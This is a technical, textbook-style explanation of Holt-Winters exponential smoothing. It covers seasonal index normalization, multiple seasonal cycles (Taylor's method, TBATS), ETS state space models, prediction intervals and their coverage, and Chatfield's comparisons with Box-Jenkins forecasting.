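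*Normalizing Seasonal Components* (2008) explains that seasonal adjustment does need corrected indices. The dealer's first-quarter sales of 118 become 106.8 with the uncorrected index of 11.2, and 107.1 with the corrected index of 10.9. Gardner says that correcting only the indices is very common in practice. According to a 1998 analysis by Lawton that Gardner reports, an analyst who does this must do it every period, or the forecasts will be biased until the level adjusts.

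In the multiplicative form, the analyst divides each index by the average index and multiplies the level and trend by that average. After the dealer's first update, the four multiplicative indices average 1.0028. The level rises from 103.58 to 103.88, the trend stays at 2.16 to two decimals, and the second-quarter index falls from 0.9500 to 0.9473. The second-quarter forecast is still 100.45.

The research on the multiplicative form is less settled. Two earlier sets of correction formulas, by Roberts and McKenzie, gave forecasts that differed from each other and from those of the ordinary equations. Archibald and Koehler's formulas leave the forecasts unchanged, so they can't improve accuracy. Gardner still considered it unknown whether forecasters could safely ignore the problem, and the only empirical test he found used the additive form.

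### Seasonal indices on data without seasons

Applying Holt-Winters to a series with no seasonal pattern makes the forecasts worse, because the starting seasonal indices consist entirely of noise. Setting γ to 0 does not solve this, because the indices then never update and the noise stays in every later forecast.

For monthly data, the size of the effect follows from the standard error given earlier for an index averaged over k years, σ × √(11 / 12k). If the level is known and constant, the noise in the index increases the standard deviation of the forecast errors as follows:

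| Seasonal indices | Increase in forecast error |
|---|---|
| γ = 0, averaged over 2 years | 21% |
| γ = 0, averaged over 5 years | 9% |
| γ = 0, averaged over 10 years | 4% |
| γ = 0.2, after many years | 5% |
| γ = 0.5, after many years | 15% |

If a series has no seasonal pattern, Holt-Winters fits its seasonal terms to noise, which makes the forecasts less accurate. A longer history reduces this error when γ = 0, but the error never disappears when γ is above 0, because new noise replaces the old. Data that a statistical office has already seasonally adjusted are a common example, and Holt's method is a better choice for them.

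Choosing the model by AIC usually prevents fitting a seasonal pattern that doesn't exist. A monthly pattern adds 12 parameters (eleven free indices and γ), which raises the AIC penalty by 24. With 60 observations, the sum of squared errors must fall by 33% to offset this. Fitting eleven indices to pure noise reduces it by only about 19% on average. AIC may also reject a real seasonal pattern if it is weak, and leaving it out can then give better forecasts than estimating it badly.

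### Several cycles at once

Hourly electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly patterns, but ordinary Holt-Winters allows only one seasonal period. Setting the period m to 168 hours, or one week, covers the daily and weekly patterns together, but the method then needs 168 seasonal indices and revises each only once a week. A yearly cycle would need about 8,766 indices.

Daily data with a yearly cycle need 365 indices. After two years of data, each index is based on only two observations, so one unusual snowstorm on 12 February can lower the forecast for every later 12 February. The equations do not make the index for that date similar to those for 11 and 13 February, although most yearly patterns are smooth. The textbook chapter *15 Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* warns that so many parameters can give a noisy, unstable model, and the R function ets does not accept seasonal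 periods above 24.

Weekly data have a further problem, since a year averages about 52.18 weeks, according to OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality*. With m = 52, the seasonal indices drift from the calendar by a week every five or six years, which matters a great deal for a shop that makes much of its profit in the week before Christmas.

Some possible cycles should be left out of the model. OTexts suggests ignoring the yearly pattern when there are only 180 days of data, and the weekly pattern in natural measurements such as temperature. But an environmental series such as air pollution from traffic may still have a weekly pattern, because people drive less at weekends.

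### Taylor's double-seasonal method

James Taylor extended multiplicative Holt-Winters to two cycles in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003). For half-hourly data, the method keeps 48 indices for the time of day, d, and 336 for the time of the week, w. The trend equation stays the same, and the others become:

Level: ℓₜ = α yₜ / (dₜ₋₄₈ × wₜ₋₃₃₆) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

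Time-of-day index: dₜ = γ yₜ / (ℓₜ × wₜ₋₃₃₆) + (1 − γ)dₜ₋₄₈

Time-of-week index: wₜ = ω yₜ / (ℓₜ × dₜ₋₄₈) + (1 − ω)wₜ₋₃₃₆

Here ω is the smoothing parameter for the weekly indices. If demand at 8 a.m. starts to rise on every day of the week, the method revises the same time-of-day index seven times a week. With γ = 0.2, the weight on the old index halves in about three days, compared with about three weeks for an ordinary method with m = 336. The weekly indices still change slowly, and they have to represent differences between days, such as a later start on Saturdays.

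Taylor found that successive forecast errors were correlated. If demand was higher than forecast at 8:00, it was likely to be higher than forecast at 8:30 as well. The method therefore adds part of the latest error e to each forecast, with a parameter ρ fitted together with the others:

forecast = (ℓₜ + h·bₜ) × dₜ₊ₕ₋₄₈ × wₜ₊ₕ₋₃₃₆ + ρ^h × e

Suppose the level plus trend is 30,000 megawatts and the indices for Monday at 8:30 are 1.10 and 1.04. The first part of the forecast is then 30,000 × 1.10 × 1.04, or 34,320 megawatts. If demand at 8:00 was 300 megawatts above its forecast and ρ is 0.9, the correction adds 270 megawatts to the forecast for 8:30, 129 to the one for noon and 2 to the one for 8:00 the next day.

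Taylor tested the method on electricity demand in England and Wales, forecasting from half an hour to a day ahead. It was more accurate than both ordinary Holt-Winters and a carefully specified ARIMA model with two seasonal cycles. According to Quantargo's *taylor*, the data cover the twelve weeks from 5 June to 27 August 2000. They are good for testing daily and weekly patterns, but they come from a single summer in one electricity system. The series ends the day before the August bank holiday and includes no public holidays, on which a method that expects an ordinary Monday would do badly.

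In 2010 Taylor added a third set of indices for the yearly cycle. None of these versions can use outside variables such as temperature, which limits their use for forecasting electricity demand. OTexts' data for the Australian state of Victoria show demand rising in both cold and hot weather, as people turn on heaters and air conditioners. A yearly index can capture the usual effect of January but not the effect of an unusually hot January.

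### Sine and cosine terms: TBATS

A smooth seasonal pattern needs far fewer numbers than one index per period if a sum of waves represents it:

seasonal effect = sum over k = 1 to K of aₖ cos(2πkt / m) + bₖ sin(2πkt / m)

The first pair of terms completes one wave per cycle, the second completes two, and so on. Three pairs describe a yearly pattern in daily data with 6 numbers instead of 365, and m can be 365.25. OTexts fitted a regression of this kind, with 33 parameters in total, to the number of calls to a North American bank in each five-minute interval, with 169 intervals a day and 845 a week.

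In that regression the waves are fixed. TBATS, which De Livera and Hyndman (2009), in *Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing*, introduced, lets them change over time. The name stands for trigonometric terms, Box-Cox transformation, ARMA errors (a model for correlated errors), trend and seasonal components. For each wave, TBATS stores the current height s and a companion value s*. At each new observation, both rotate by the angle λ = 360° × k / m, and each takes in a share of the latest error e:

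sₜ = sₜ₋₁ cos λ + s*ₜ₋₁ sin λ + γ₁e

s*ₜ = −sₜ₋₁ sin λ + s*ₜ₋₁ cos λ + γ₂e

For a monthly series with one wave, λ is 30°. If s is 10 and s* is 0, and there are no errors, the next six values of s are 8.66, 5, 0, −5, −8.66 and −10. With γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0, an error of 2 adds 0.2 to the current value of s, adds 0.17 to next month's value and subtracts 0.2 from the value six months later. Each observation therefore revises the whole seasonal pattern, whereas in Holt-Winters it revises one seasonal index.

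Representing the seasonal pattern with pairs of waves helps when the pattern is smooth, as with average daily temperatures. It is less suitable for a sharp Christmas peak, which needs many pairs. For short cycles, the reduction in the number of values to estimate can also be small. OTexts applied a fixed-wave model to monthly spending in Australian cafes and restaurants, and five pairs of waves gave the best information criterion value. Those five pairs need 10 numbers, only one fewer than 11 free indices.

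De Livera and Hyndman report excellent forecasts in three empirical studies, but they were testing their own method. According to the chapter on long seasonal cycles, TBATS can be slow to fit and, like Taylor's method, can't use outside variables. A simpler alternative is to remove the daily and weekly patterns by decomposition, forecast each by repeating its last cycle, and apply ETS without a seasonal component to what remains.

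### Cycles of varying length

All these methods require a cycle whose length is known in advance, which business cycles do not have. The textbook section *2.3 Time series patterns* calls a pattern "seasonal" only if its frequency is unchanging and tied to the calendar, and calls fluctuations of varying length "cyclic". Sunspots and El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns at irregular intervals of roughly two to seven years, are cyclic in this sense.

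Holt-Winters does not suit a series whose cycle length varies, even if m is set to the average length. Suppose El Niño peaks three, nine, thirteen and sixteen years after an earlier peak. The average gap is four years, so m would be 48 months. Within a repeating four-year cycle, those peaks would fall three, one, one and zero years after the start. The seasonal indices would therefore average strong and weak years together, and the forecast date of the next peak would have no physical meaning.

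A forecast that gets the timing of a cycle wrong can be less accurate than one that ignores the cycle. Suppose the fluctuation is a smooth wave of amplitude A, and the forecast has the right amplitude and cycle length but is out of step by an angle θ. Its mean squared error is A²(1 − cos θ), while a flat forecast at the average has a mean squared error of A² / 2. The wave forecast is therefore better only if θ is less than 60°, or one-sixth of a cycle. For a four-year cycle, the timing error must be less than eight months. When the actual gaps range from two to seven years, a forecast based on the average gap will often be off by more than that.

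Holt-Winters with m = 12 treats the irregular cycle as movement in the level and trend. Its forecasts lag behind an upswing and then keep rising after the peak, as in the turning-point example. Some of the upswing also enters the seasonal indices. El Niño events tend to peak around December, so a strong one can raise the December index for Pacific sea temperatures and make the forecast for the following December too high.

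An ARIMA model can partly represent an irregular cycle, because its forecast can depend on several recent values and turn back towards the average after a run of high ones. It still can't predict distant turning points. *8.1 Stationarity and differencing* explains that when cycles vary in length, nobody can be sure beforehand where the peaks and troughs will be.

Moving holidays cause a milder version of the problem. Easter can fall in March or April, so a monthly index for March mixes years with and without Easter sales. But the dates are known years ahead, so an analyst can estimate the effect separately and remove it before smoothing. TBATS can include the Islamic calendar year, which is about 354 days long, as a second cycle alongside the solar year.

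## Forecast errors, the statistical model and prediction intervals

After the first quarter, the heating oil dealer's forecast for the same quarter a year later was 123.72. To decide how much storage to rent, the dealer also needs to know how far sales could be from that figure. The Holt-Winters equations alone don't give this margin, because they produce a single number for each period. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes such a forecasting method from a model, which describes mathematically how the data arise, including their randomness. With a model, an analyst can calculate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.

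### One random error for every component

The ETS model for additive Holt-Winters takes the error form of the equations and replaces the observed forecast error e with a random error ε:

Observation: yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ + εₜ

Level: ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

Trend: bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβεₜ

Seasonal index: sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γεₜ

The model assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ in every period. Each period's error appears in all four equations. When the dealer sells more than forecast, the model treats the resulting changes in the level, trend and first-quarter index as real changes in the business, not just as revised estimates.

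Earlier statisticians gave each component its own random error. According to Gardner, those models become complex once they include a trend and seasons, and researchers never found one that corresponds to multiplicative Holt-Winters.

OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* labels each model by its error, trend and seasonal pattern, so additive Holt-Winters with additive errors is ETS(A,A,A). It also uses β for the product of what the Holt-Winters equations call α and β, so the dealer's β of 0.1 becomes 0.03 in that notation.

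### Additive and multiplicative errors

An additive error is an amount in the units of the data. A multiplicative error is a fraction of the forecast, so the observation equation for multiplicative Holt-Winters becomes:

yₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁) × sₜ₋ₘ × (1 + εₜ)

If ε has a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical error is 4.6 in a quarter with a forecast of 91.71 and 6.1 in one with a forecast of 121.06. Errors that grow with the forecast are often more realistic for sales, since a cold spell changes demand for heating oil by more in winter than in summer. The type of error is a separate choice from the type of seasonal pattern, so an additive pattern can have multiplicative errors.

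In *Forecasting Models and Prediction Intervals for the Multiplicative Holt-winters Method*, Koehler, Snyder and Ord showed that models with different error structures can give the same multiplicative Holt-Winters forecasts but different prediction intervals. In practice the forecasts usually differ slightly too, because the error structure affects the fitted parameters.

### How automatic ETS selects a model

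*A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) used such models to automate the choice between methods. Each model has a likelihood, so a program can compare the models by an information criterion. The R function ets starts from 18 combinations of two types of error, three trends (none, straight-line or damped) and three seasonal patterns (none, additive or multiplicative). It leaves out the three with additive errors and a multiplicative seasonal pattern, for a reason explained below, and fits the other 15. Only three of the 15 are Holt-Winters with a straight-line trend.

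The function keeps the model with the lowest AICc, a version of AIC with a heavier penalty for short series:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of observations, and k counts the smoothing parameters, the free starting values and σ. Simple exponential smoothing has a k of 3, and adding a monthly seasonal pattern raises it to 15. With additive errors, the program adds the pattern only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least this much:

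| Length of series | Using AIC | Using AICc |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 33% | 44% |
| 24 months | 63% | 97% |

With two years of data, selecting by AICc therefore gives a seasonal model only when the seasonal pattern is very clear. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested automatic ETS and ARIMA on 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes. Both did worst on seasonal series with only two cycles, where falling back on non-seasonal models caused large errors. An analyst who knows that a short series is seasonal should specify a seasonal model instead of leaving the choice to the software.

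AICc is calculated from the likelihood, which depends only on the errors of forecasts one period ahead. Two models with nearly the same AICc can therefore have very different trends and give very different forecasts five years ahead.

### Is Holt-Winters a special case of ARIMA?

When Gardner published an earlier review in 1985, many forecasters thought they could disregard exponential smoothing, either because it was a special case of ARIMA or because it had no statistical basis. The first objection is correct for the additive form with additive errors. To find the equivalent ARIMA model, take each quarter's change in sales and subtract the change in the same quarter a year earlier:

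dₜ = (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋ₘ − yₜ₋ₘ₋₁)

This removes the level, the trend and the seasonal pattern, and leaves only the random errors. With the dealer's parameters, the result is:

dₜ = εₜ − 0.67εₜ₋₁ + 0.03εₜ₋₂ + 0.03εₜ₋₃ − 0.77εₜ₋₄ + 0.50εₜ₋₅

The general formula, which SAS gives in its own notation, puts a weight of α + αβ − 1 on the error from 1 period ago, αβ on each error from 2 to m − 1 periods ago, αβ + γ − 1 on the error from m periods ago and 1 − α − γ on the error from m + 1 periods ago. A monthly series has thirteen weights, all determined by three parameters. Gardner considers most of the seasonal equivalents too complex for anyone to be likely to find by the Box-Jenkins procedure. A common seasonal ARIMA model for monthly data uses only the errors from 1, 12 and 13 months ago, so it omits the αβ terms for errors from 2 to 11 months ago.

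The multiplicative form has no ARIMA equivalent because it divides observations by indices that depend on earlier observations, whereas an ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past observations. Models with multiplicative errors also have no ARIMA equivalent, even if their trend and seasonal pattern are additive. Some ARIMA models have no exponential smoothing equivalent, such as those whose forecasts return to a fixed average.

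Even where the objection is correct, it isn't a reason to prefer ARIMA. Gardner describes a simulation in which Hyndman generated data from the ARIMA model equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, then used AIC to choose among a few ARIMA models. The chosen models had significantly larger squared errors than simple exponential smoothing, because AIC often selected the wrong model.

### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

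A forecast made today can miss because of the random error in the target quarter, and because errors in the quarters before it will change the level, trend and indices. As shown earlier, an error ε changes the forecast j periods later by cⱼε, where:

cⱼ = α + αβj, plus γ when j is a multiple of m

The forecast error h periods ahead is therefore:

εₜ₊ₕ + c₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + c₂εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + cₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁

The errors are independent, so their variances add:

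forecast variance = σ²(1 + c₁² + c₂² + … + cₕ₋₁²)

For the dealer, the first three values of c are 0.33, 0.36 and 0.39. Their squares sum to 0.39, so the variance four quarters ahead is 1.39σ² and the standard deviation is 1.18σ. The fourth value is 0.62 because it includes the seasonal parameter of 0.2, so the uncertainty increases more sharply at the fifth quarter. The textbook section *Forecasting with ETS models* gives a single formula for this sum.

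Some programs and books instead multiply σ by √h. Both Gardner and Chatfield warn against this rule, which is correct only for a random walk, where every c is 1. The table compares the two calculations for σ = 5:

| Quarters ahead | Standard deviation | √h rule | 95% interval, σ = 5 | 95% interval under the √h rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| 4 | 1.18σ | 2.00σ | ±11.6 | ±19.6 |
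| 8 | 1.57σ | 2.83σ | ±15.4 | ±27.7 |
| 20 | 3.08σ | 4.47σ | ±30.2 | ±43.8 |
| 40 | 6.37σ | 6.32σ | ±62.5 | ±62.0 |

With normal errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. The dealer's interval for the next first quarter is 123.72 ± 11.6, or 112.2 to 135.3. The √h rule would give a wider interval, 104.1 to 143.3, and the dealer might therefore rent storage that is very unlikely to be needed. Beyond ten years, the rule's intervals are too narrow because uncertainty about the slope eventually grows faster than √h.

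Each interval applies to a single quarter. Chatfield points out that the chance of at least one value falling outside its own 95% interval is much greater than 5%. The intervals also can't be combined as if their errors were independent, since a rise in the level affects all the quarters that follow. The dealer's forecast total for the next four quarters is 438. Assuming independent errors gives an interval of ±21, but the correct one under the model is ±31.

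In the multiplicative form, an error's effect also depends on the seasons. SAS approximates this by multiplying each c by the target season's index and dividing by the index of the season in which the error occurs. For the dealer, a third-quarter error has a weight of 0.33 × 1.10 / 0.85 = 0.43 in the fourth quarter. Intervals are therefore wider at seasonal peaks, and a quiet quarter can have a narrower interval than an earlier, busier one.

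### Models with infinite forecast variance

Some ETS models have no finite forecast variance at longer horizons. In *Some nonlinear exponential smoothing models are unstable*, Hyndman and Akram (2006) examined thirty models and found this problem in eleven. Nine of the eleven, including multiplicative Holt-Winters with additive errors, combine additive errors with a multiplicative trend (one that grows by a percentage each period) or a multiplicative seasonal pattern. The other two have multiplicative errors, a multiplicative trend and additive seasonality.

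Division causes the problem in multiplicative Holt-Winters. An additive error ε changes the level by αε / s and the seasonal index by γε / (ℓ + b). Because normal errors can be of any size, the level and the indices can come extremely close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers produces changes so large that their average square is infinite. With multiplicative errors, the forecast error is (ℓ + b) × s × ε, so dividing it by s leaves (ℓ + b)ε and the problem disappears.

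The dealer's level is near 100 and has a negligible chance of falling almost to zero, so simulating several thousand possible futures would give a sensible interval. The danger is greater for series such as the dry-summer rainfall described earlier, whose July index is 0.04. Hyndman and Akram recommend using multiplicative errors with any multiplicative trend or seasonal pattern, and never combining a multiplicative trend with additive seasonality. This is why ets leaves out three of its 18 combinations by default.

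### Why real intervals are too narrow

The variance formula covers only the random errors and treats everything else as known, but in practice the smoothing parameters are estimates. If the dealer's true β is 0.2 and the program estimates 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.08σ five years ahead when the actual value is at least 4.48σ. An interval meant to cover 95% of outcomes then covers at most 82%.

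The estimate of σ also tends to be too small, because the program chose the parameters and starting values to fit those same data. With 24 quarterly observations and eight unknowns, dividing the sum of squared errors by 24 instead of 16 understates σ by about 18%. This alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval for one quarter ahead to about 89%. Some programs correct for this error.

The model itself may be wrong. Chatfield describes how David Draper compared ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future under a given model, the only kind an ordinary interval includes, made up only about 20% of the total.

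A model that was right for the past can fail if growth or seasonal patterns change, as they did in many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis. Errors are also often not normally distributed. Outliers make very large errors more common than the formula allows, and growing series that can't fall below zero tend to have larger errors upwards than downwards. Taking logs often reduces this asymmetry, and the analyst can convert the resulting interval back to the original units without the correction that the mean needs.

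Researchers measure coverage by counting how many actual values fall inside the intervals. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a repost of an article by Hyndman, reports that in a 2002 study nominal 95% intervals from ETS models covered only 71% to 87% of actual values. Those tests used the M1 competition data, which include the 1,001 series described earlier, and the M3 data. *Forecast Combination* (2016) later tested automatic methods on all 3,003 M3 series:

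| Intervals | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ETS, default intervals | 75% | 90% |
| Automatic ETS, simulated with resampled errors | 72% | 88% |
| Automatic ARIMA, default intervals | 74% | 88% |
| Widest range of the default ETS and ARIMA intervals | 83% | 94% |

The last row suggests a simple remedy, using the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits. Ellis (2016) tested this more widely in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* and found that it worked well for 95% intervals on seasonal data, but that the intervals were still too narrow for non-seasonal series.

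Coverage depends heavily on the data. Ellis found that automatic ETS intervals were accurate or better for monthly and quarterly tourism series. In M3 they were accurate only for monthly series, and in M1 they were not accurate at any frequency.

Coverage generally improved at longer horizons in the M3 test, because the intervals widened, but it fell in *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026), a study of medical data. With α = 0.1, nominal 95% intervals covered about 88% of values five periods ahead but only 74% twenty periods ahead. When α is that small, the formula for simple exponential smoothing widens the interval by only 9% over twenty periods, so the data soon fall outside it if there is any real drift in the level.

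### Simulated, empirical and conformal intervals

A program can calculate prediction intervals by simulation instead of a formula. It draws a random error for each future period, runs the model's equations forward, and repeats this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of simulated values for a period is its 95% interval. This works for models without a variance formula, and the program can draw from past errors instead of a normal distribution. Snyder and Grose's *Business forecasting with exponential smoothing* (1996) found, in a simulation study of simple and trend-corrected exponential smoothing, that a parametric bootstrap, which draws errors from a fitted distribution, gave the most reliable intervals.

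Ordinary simulation still treats the fitted model and its parameters as correct, which may be why it did not improve coverage on the M3 series.

Empirical intervals are based on the method's past forecast errors. Chatfield describes a 1971 proposal by Williams and Goodman, who forecast the number of business telephone lines from a moving starting point and collected the errors. These errors include the effects of estimated parameters and a wrong model. But a short series provides few errors at long horizons, and their size may jump erratically from one horizon to the next. Gardner instead tested the damped trend on M1 data with a multiplier large enough for any error distribution, which for a 95% interval is 4.47 instead of 1.96. Coverage was close to the target, although Chatfield objected that such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

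Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, combined past errors with the model's formula. They took the shape of the distribution from errors one month ahead and used the ETS forecast variance to widen it at longer horizons. They tested this on 14,407 monthly series from M4, a later forecasting competition, at horizons of up to a year. Compared with the default distributions from automatic ETS, CRPS improved by these amounts:

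| How past errors were used | Errors from the fitting data | Errors from earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | 3.25% | 1.76% |
| Absolute errors (conformal prediction) | 3.14% | 1.79% |
| Quantile regression on the forecast | 0.52% | 2.30% |
| Error size that varies over time (GARCH) | 0.21% | 0.02% |

Using errors from the fitting data usually worked better and was much faster. Collecting errors from earlier forecasts meant refitting ETS every month, which took 83 seconds per series instead of 0.45. The gains are modest, and every series had at least 27 years of data. A firm with five years of monthly sales would have far fewer errors from which to estimate the shape.

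Conformal prediction uses the sizes of past errors to set the width of the interval. Suppose the dealer has ten past errors from forecasts made a year ahead. If the next error is equally likely to take any place when all eleven are ranked by size, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. The forecast plus or minus the largest past error therefore covers 91% of outcomes. Using the second largest covers 82%.

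*pyconformal* (2026) reports this mistake in an existing forecasting library. The library's 90% intervals, based on ten past forecasts, covered only about 80% of the values in three real series, because it used a value just above the second-largest error. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors. To get that many from quarterly forecasts made a year ahead, the dealer would need more than five years of data beyond those used for the first fit.

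The ranking argument fails if the errors become larger. In simulations with a sudden structural shift, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that the coverage of plain conformal 90% intervals fell to about 84%. Adaptive versions, which widen the intervals after misses, stayed close to 90%. They still need time to react, so all six adaptive methods in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) temporarily lost coverage when the errors grew.

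*Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) tested 95% conformal prediction intervals for ETS and ARIMA forecasts up to ten steps ahead. Coverage was below 95% with the plain method and above 95% with a sequential version, and the results differed only marginally between ETS and ARIMA. For annual totals of monthly sales, *Simulation-Augmented Multi-Step Split Conformal Prediction for Aggregated Forecasts* (2026) used errors from held-back data to improve on the coverage of ordinary simulation, but the intervals were wider.

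None of these tests shows that conformal intervals are always better than the formula for Holt-Winters. Using past errors makes sense when the history is long, but with only a few years of data, the formula is often the only practical choice. The analyst should then treat its 95% interval as covering perhaps 85% or 90% of outcomes.

### What correlated errors reveal

The variance formula assumes that successive errors are unrelated. If a positive error tends to follow another positive one, the latest error contains information that the forecast has not used, and the intervals are also wrong. An analyst can check for this by calculating the correlation between each error and the one before it. With 60 errors, a correlation beyond about ±0.26 is unlikely to be due to chance.

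Positive correlation between neighbouring errors may mean α is too small and the level is lagging behind the data, while negative correlation may mean α is too large. Correlation between errors a year apart suggests that the seasonal indices are adapting too slowly or too quickly. A break can also produce a run of errors with the same sign, as the dealer's new contract did. Refitting the parameters or adjusting for the break should come first.

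If the correlation remains, a simple fix is to add part of the latest error to the forecast, as Taylor did for electricity demand and Chatfield did for economic series in 1978. If each error equals λ times the previous one plus independent noise, then after an error e, the expected next error is λe and the expected error h periods ahead is λ^h × e. This is the amount to add to the ordinary forecast for that period.

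With λ = 0.4, the dealer's error of 6 adds 2.4 to the next forecast, 0.96 to the second, 0.38 to the third and 0.15 to the fourth. Each correction is 40% of the one before, so the adjustment hardly changes forecasts a year ahead. One quarter ahead, it multiplies the standard deviation of the errors by √(1 − λ²), a reduction of 8% for λ = 0.4 and 40% for λ = 0.8.

The correction is exact only one period ahead. For a forecast two quarters ahead, the simple formula leaves out another 0.33 × 2.4 = 0.79, because the expected error of 2.4 in the first quarter also changes the level and trend. A full model with correlated errors can include both effects. De Livera's *Automatic forecasting with a modified exponential smoothing state space framework* adds such errors to exponential smoothing and reports competitive accuracy on the M1 and M3 series.

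## Accuracy on economic series

Statistical offices publish many economic series with the seasonal pattern already removed, including most headline figures for employment and output. The seasonal indices of Holt-Winters fit only noise in such data, so tests on official statistics often use Holt's method or automatic ETS instead. Holt-Winters suits unadjusted series, such as shop sales or hotel nights.

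Official figures also change after publication. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites evidence that revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A revision can even reverse the sign of reported growth (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025, *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*).

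Exponential smoothing gives the most weight to the newest figures, which are the most likely to be revised. Suppose the first estimate of a quarter's seasonally adjusted figure is 2 units too high. With β = 0.1, Holt's forecast for four quarters later is 0.8 too high if α = 0.3 and 1.7 too high if α = 0.6. When the figure is revised, the analyst has to rerun the method from the quarter it covers, because an ordinary update would leave the old error in the level and trend.

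Growth also speeds up and slows down with the business cycle. A straight-line trend continues in its old direction for some time after each turning point, so a test that covers only a steady expansion makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would be over a full cycle.

### Box-Jenkins and automatic Holt-Winters in the 1970s

Paul Newbold and Clive Granger (1974) and D. J. Reid (1975) each compared forecasting methods on more than 100 macroeconomic series. According to Chatfield, Holt-Winters was about as accurate as the best of the other simple automatic methods, but Box-Jenkins forecasts were better on about two-thirds of the series. In Newbold and Granger's results, Box-Jenkins forecasts were sometimes much more accurate than Holt-Winters forecasts, which were rarely more than slightly better. The advantage of Box-Jenkins shrank at longer horizons.

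The studies compared an expert using Box-Jenkins with a program using Holt-Winters. An analyst examined each series and chose an ARIMA model for it, while the program applied the multiplicative form of Holt-Winters to every seasonal series, whether or not it suited the data. This unequal comparison was still useful to a firm with thousands of products, which could not have paid an expert to examine each one. Box-Jenkins also needed at least 50 observations to have a good chance of success.

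Newbold and Granger found an easy way to improve on Holt-Winters. They combined its forecast with one from stepwise autoregression, a program that selects which past values to use in a regression. The combination reduced the squared error of Holt-Winters by 20% on average and was about as accurate as Box-Jenkins.

### Chatfield's seven series

Chatfield wanted to know how much of the gap between Holt-Winters and Box-Jenkins came from running Holt-Winters without judgement. Newbold supplied seven monthly series on which Box-Jenkins had done better. The squared error of Box-Jenkins had been 0.4 to 0.7 times that of Holt-Winters on the six seasonal series, and 0.8 to 0.9 times on the seventh, a non-seasonal series of interest rates. Newbold and Granger's fitted models no longer existed, so Chatfield reran automatic Holt-Winters to get a baseline.

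The program took its starting trend and seasonal indices from the first two years. It then chose the smoothing parameters that gave the smallest squared errors one month ahead, leaving the first two or three years out of the sum. It used the multiplicative form for the six seasonal series. The table shows the estimates, with the correlation between each month's forecast error and the one before:

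| Series | Level parameter | Seasonal parameter | Trend parameter | Error correlation, fitting period | Error correlation, forecast period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on short-term government securities | 0.8 | None | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Television licences | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Juvenile recruitment, National Coal Board | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Manufacturing employment, Canada | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
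| Manufacturing production, Canada | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Unemployment, Belgium | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Hourly earnings in manufacturing, Canada | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Reid had given 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 as typical values for the level, seasonal and trend parameters. Most of these estimates are far higher than his, and Chatfield concluded that analysts should always estimate the parameters instead of guessing them.

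Even where Holt-Winters had lost, its forecasts one month ahead explained between 77% and over 99% of the variation in the forecast period. A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the method forecast well, however. Hourly earnings, for example, rose so steadily that repeating the last value would also have explained most of their variation.

The largest improvement came from looking at a graph of the number of television licences, which showed a small seasonal pattern that disappeared after the first four or five of the fourteen years used for fitting. Chatfield replaced the seasonal model with Holt's method, and the best level parameter rose from 0.3 to 0.8. The unexplained share of the variation in the forecast period fell from 8.5% to 3.6%, a 58% reduction in squared error. Box-Jenkins had reduced squared error by only 30% to 40% in the original study, although from a different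 baseline.

The seasonal parameter of 1.0 probably explains much of the forecast error. With that value, each month's seasonal index depends entirely on the same month a year earlier, so noise in one year carries over into the next year's seasonal pattern.

Several other changes made little difference. Chatfield tried dropping the early years of three series whose seasonal patterns had shrunk or vanished, but the forecasts did not improve on average. The seasonal swings in Canadian hourly earnings shrank as earnings rose, which neither form of Holt-Winters can represent, and the additive form fitted the series hardly better than the multiplicative one. Starting all the seasonal indices for this series at 1 helped slightly, because the true seasonal pattern was weaker than the noise in the first two years.

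### The repair for correlated errors

In five of the seven series, each error in the fitting period was significantly and positively correlated with the one before it. Chatfield applied the correction described earlier to these five, adding λe to the next forecast, with λ set to the correlation from the fitting period. Squared errors fell by an average of 23% on four of the five and rose by 2% on the fifth, television licences. The average reduction over all seven series was 12%.

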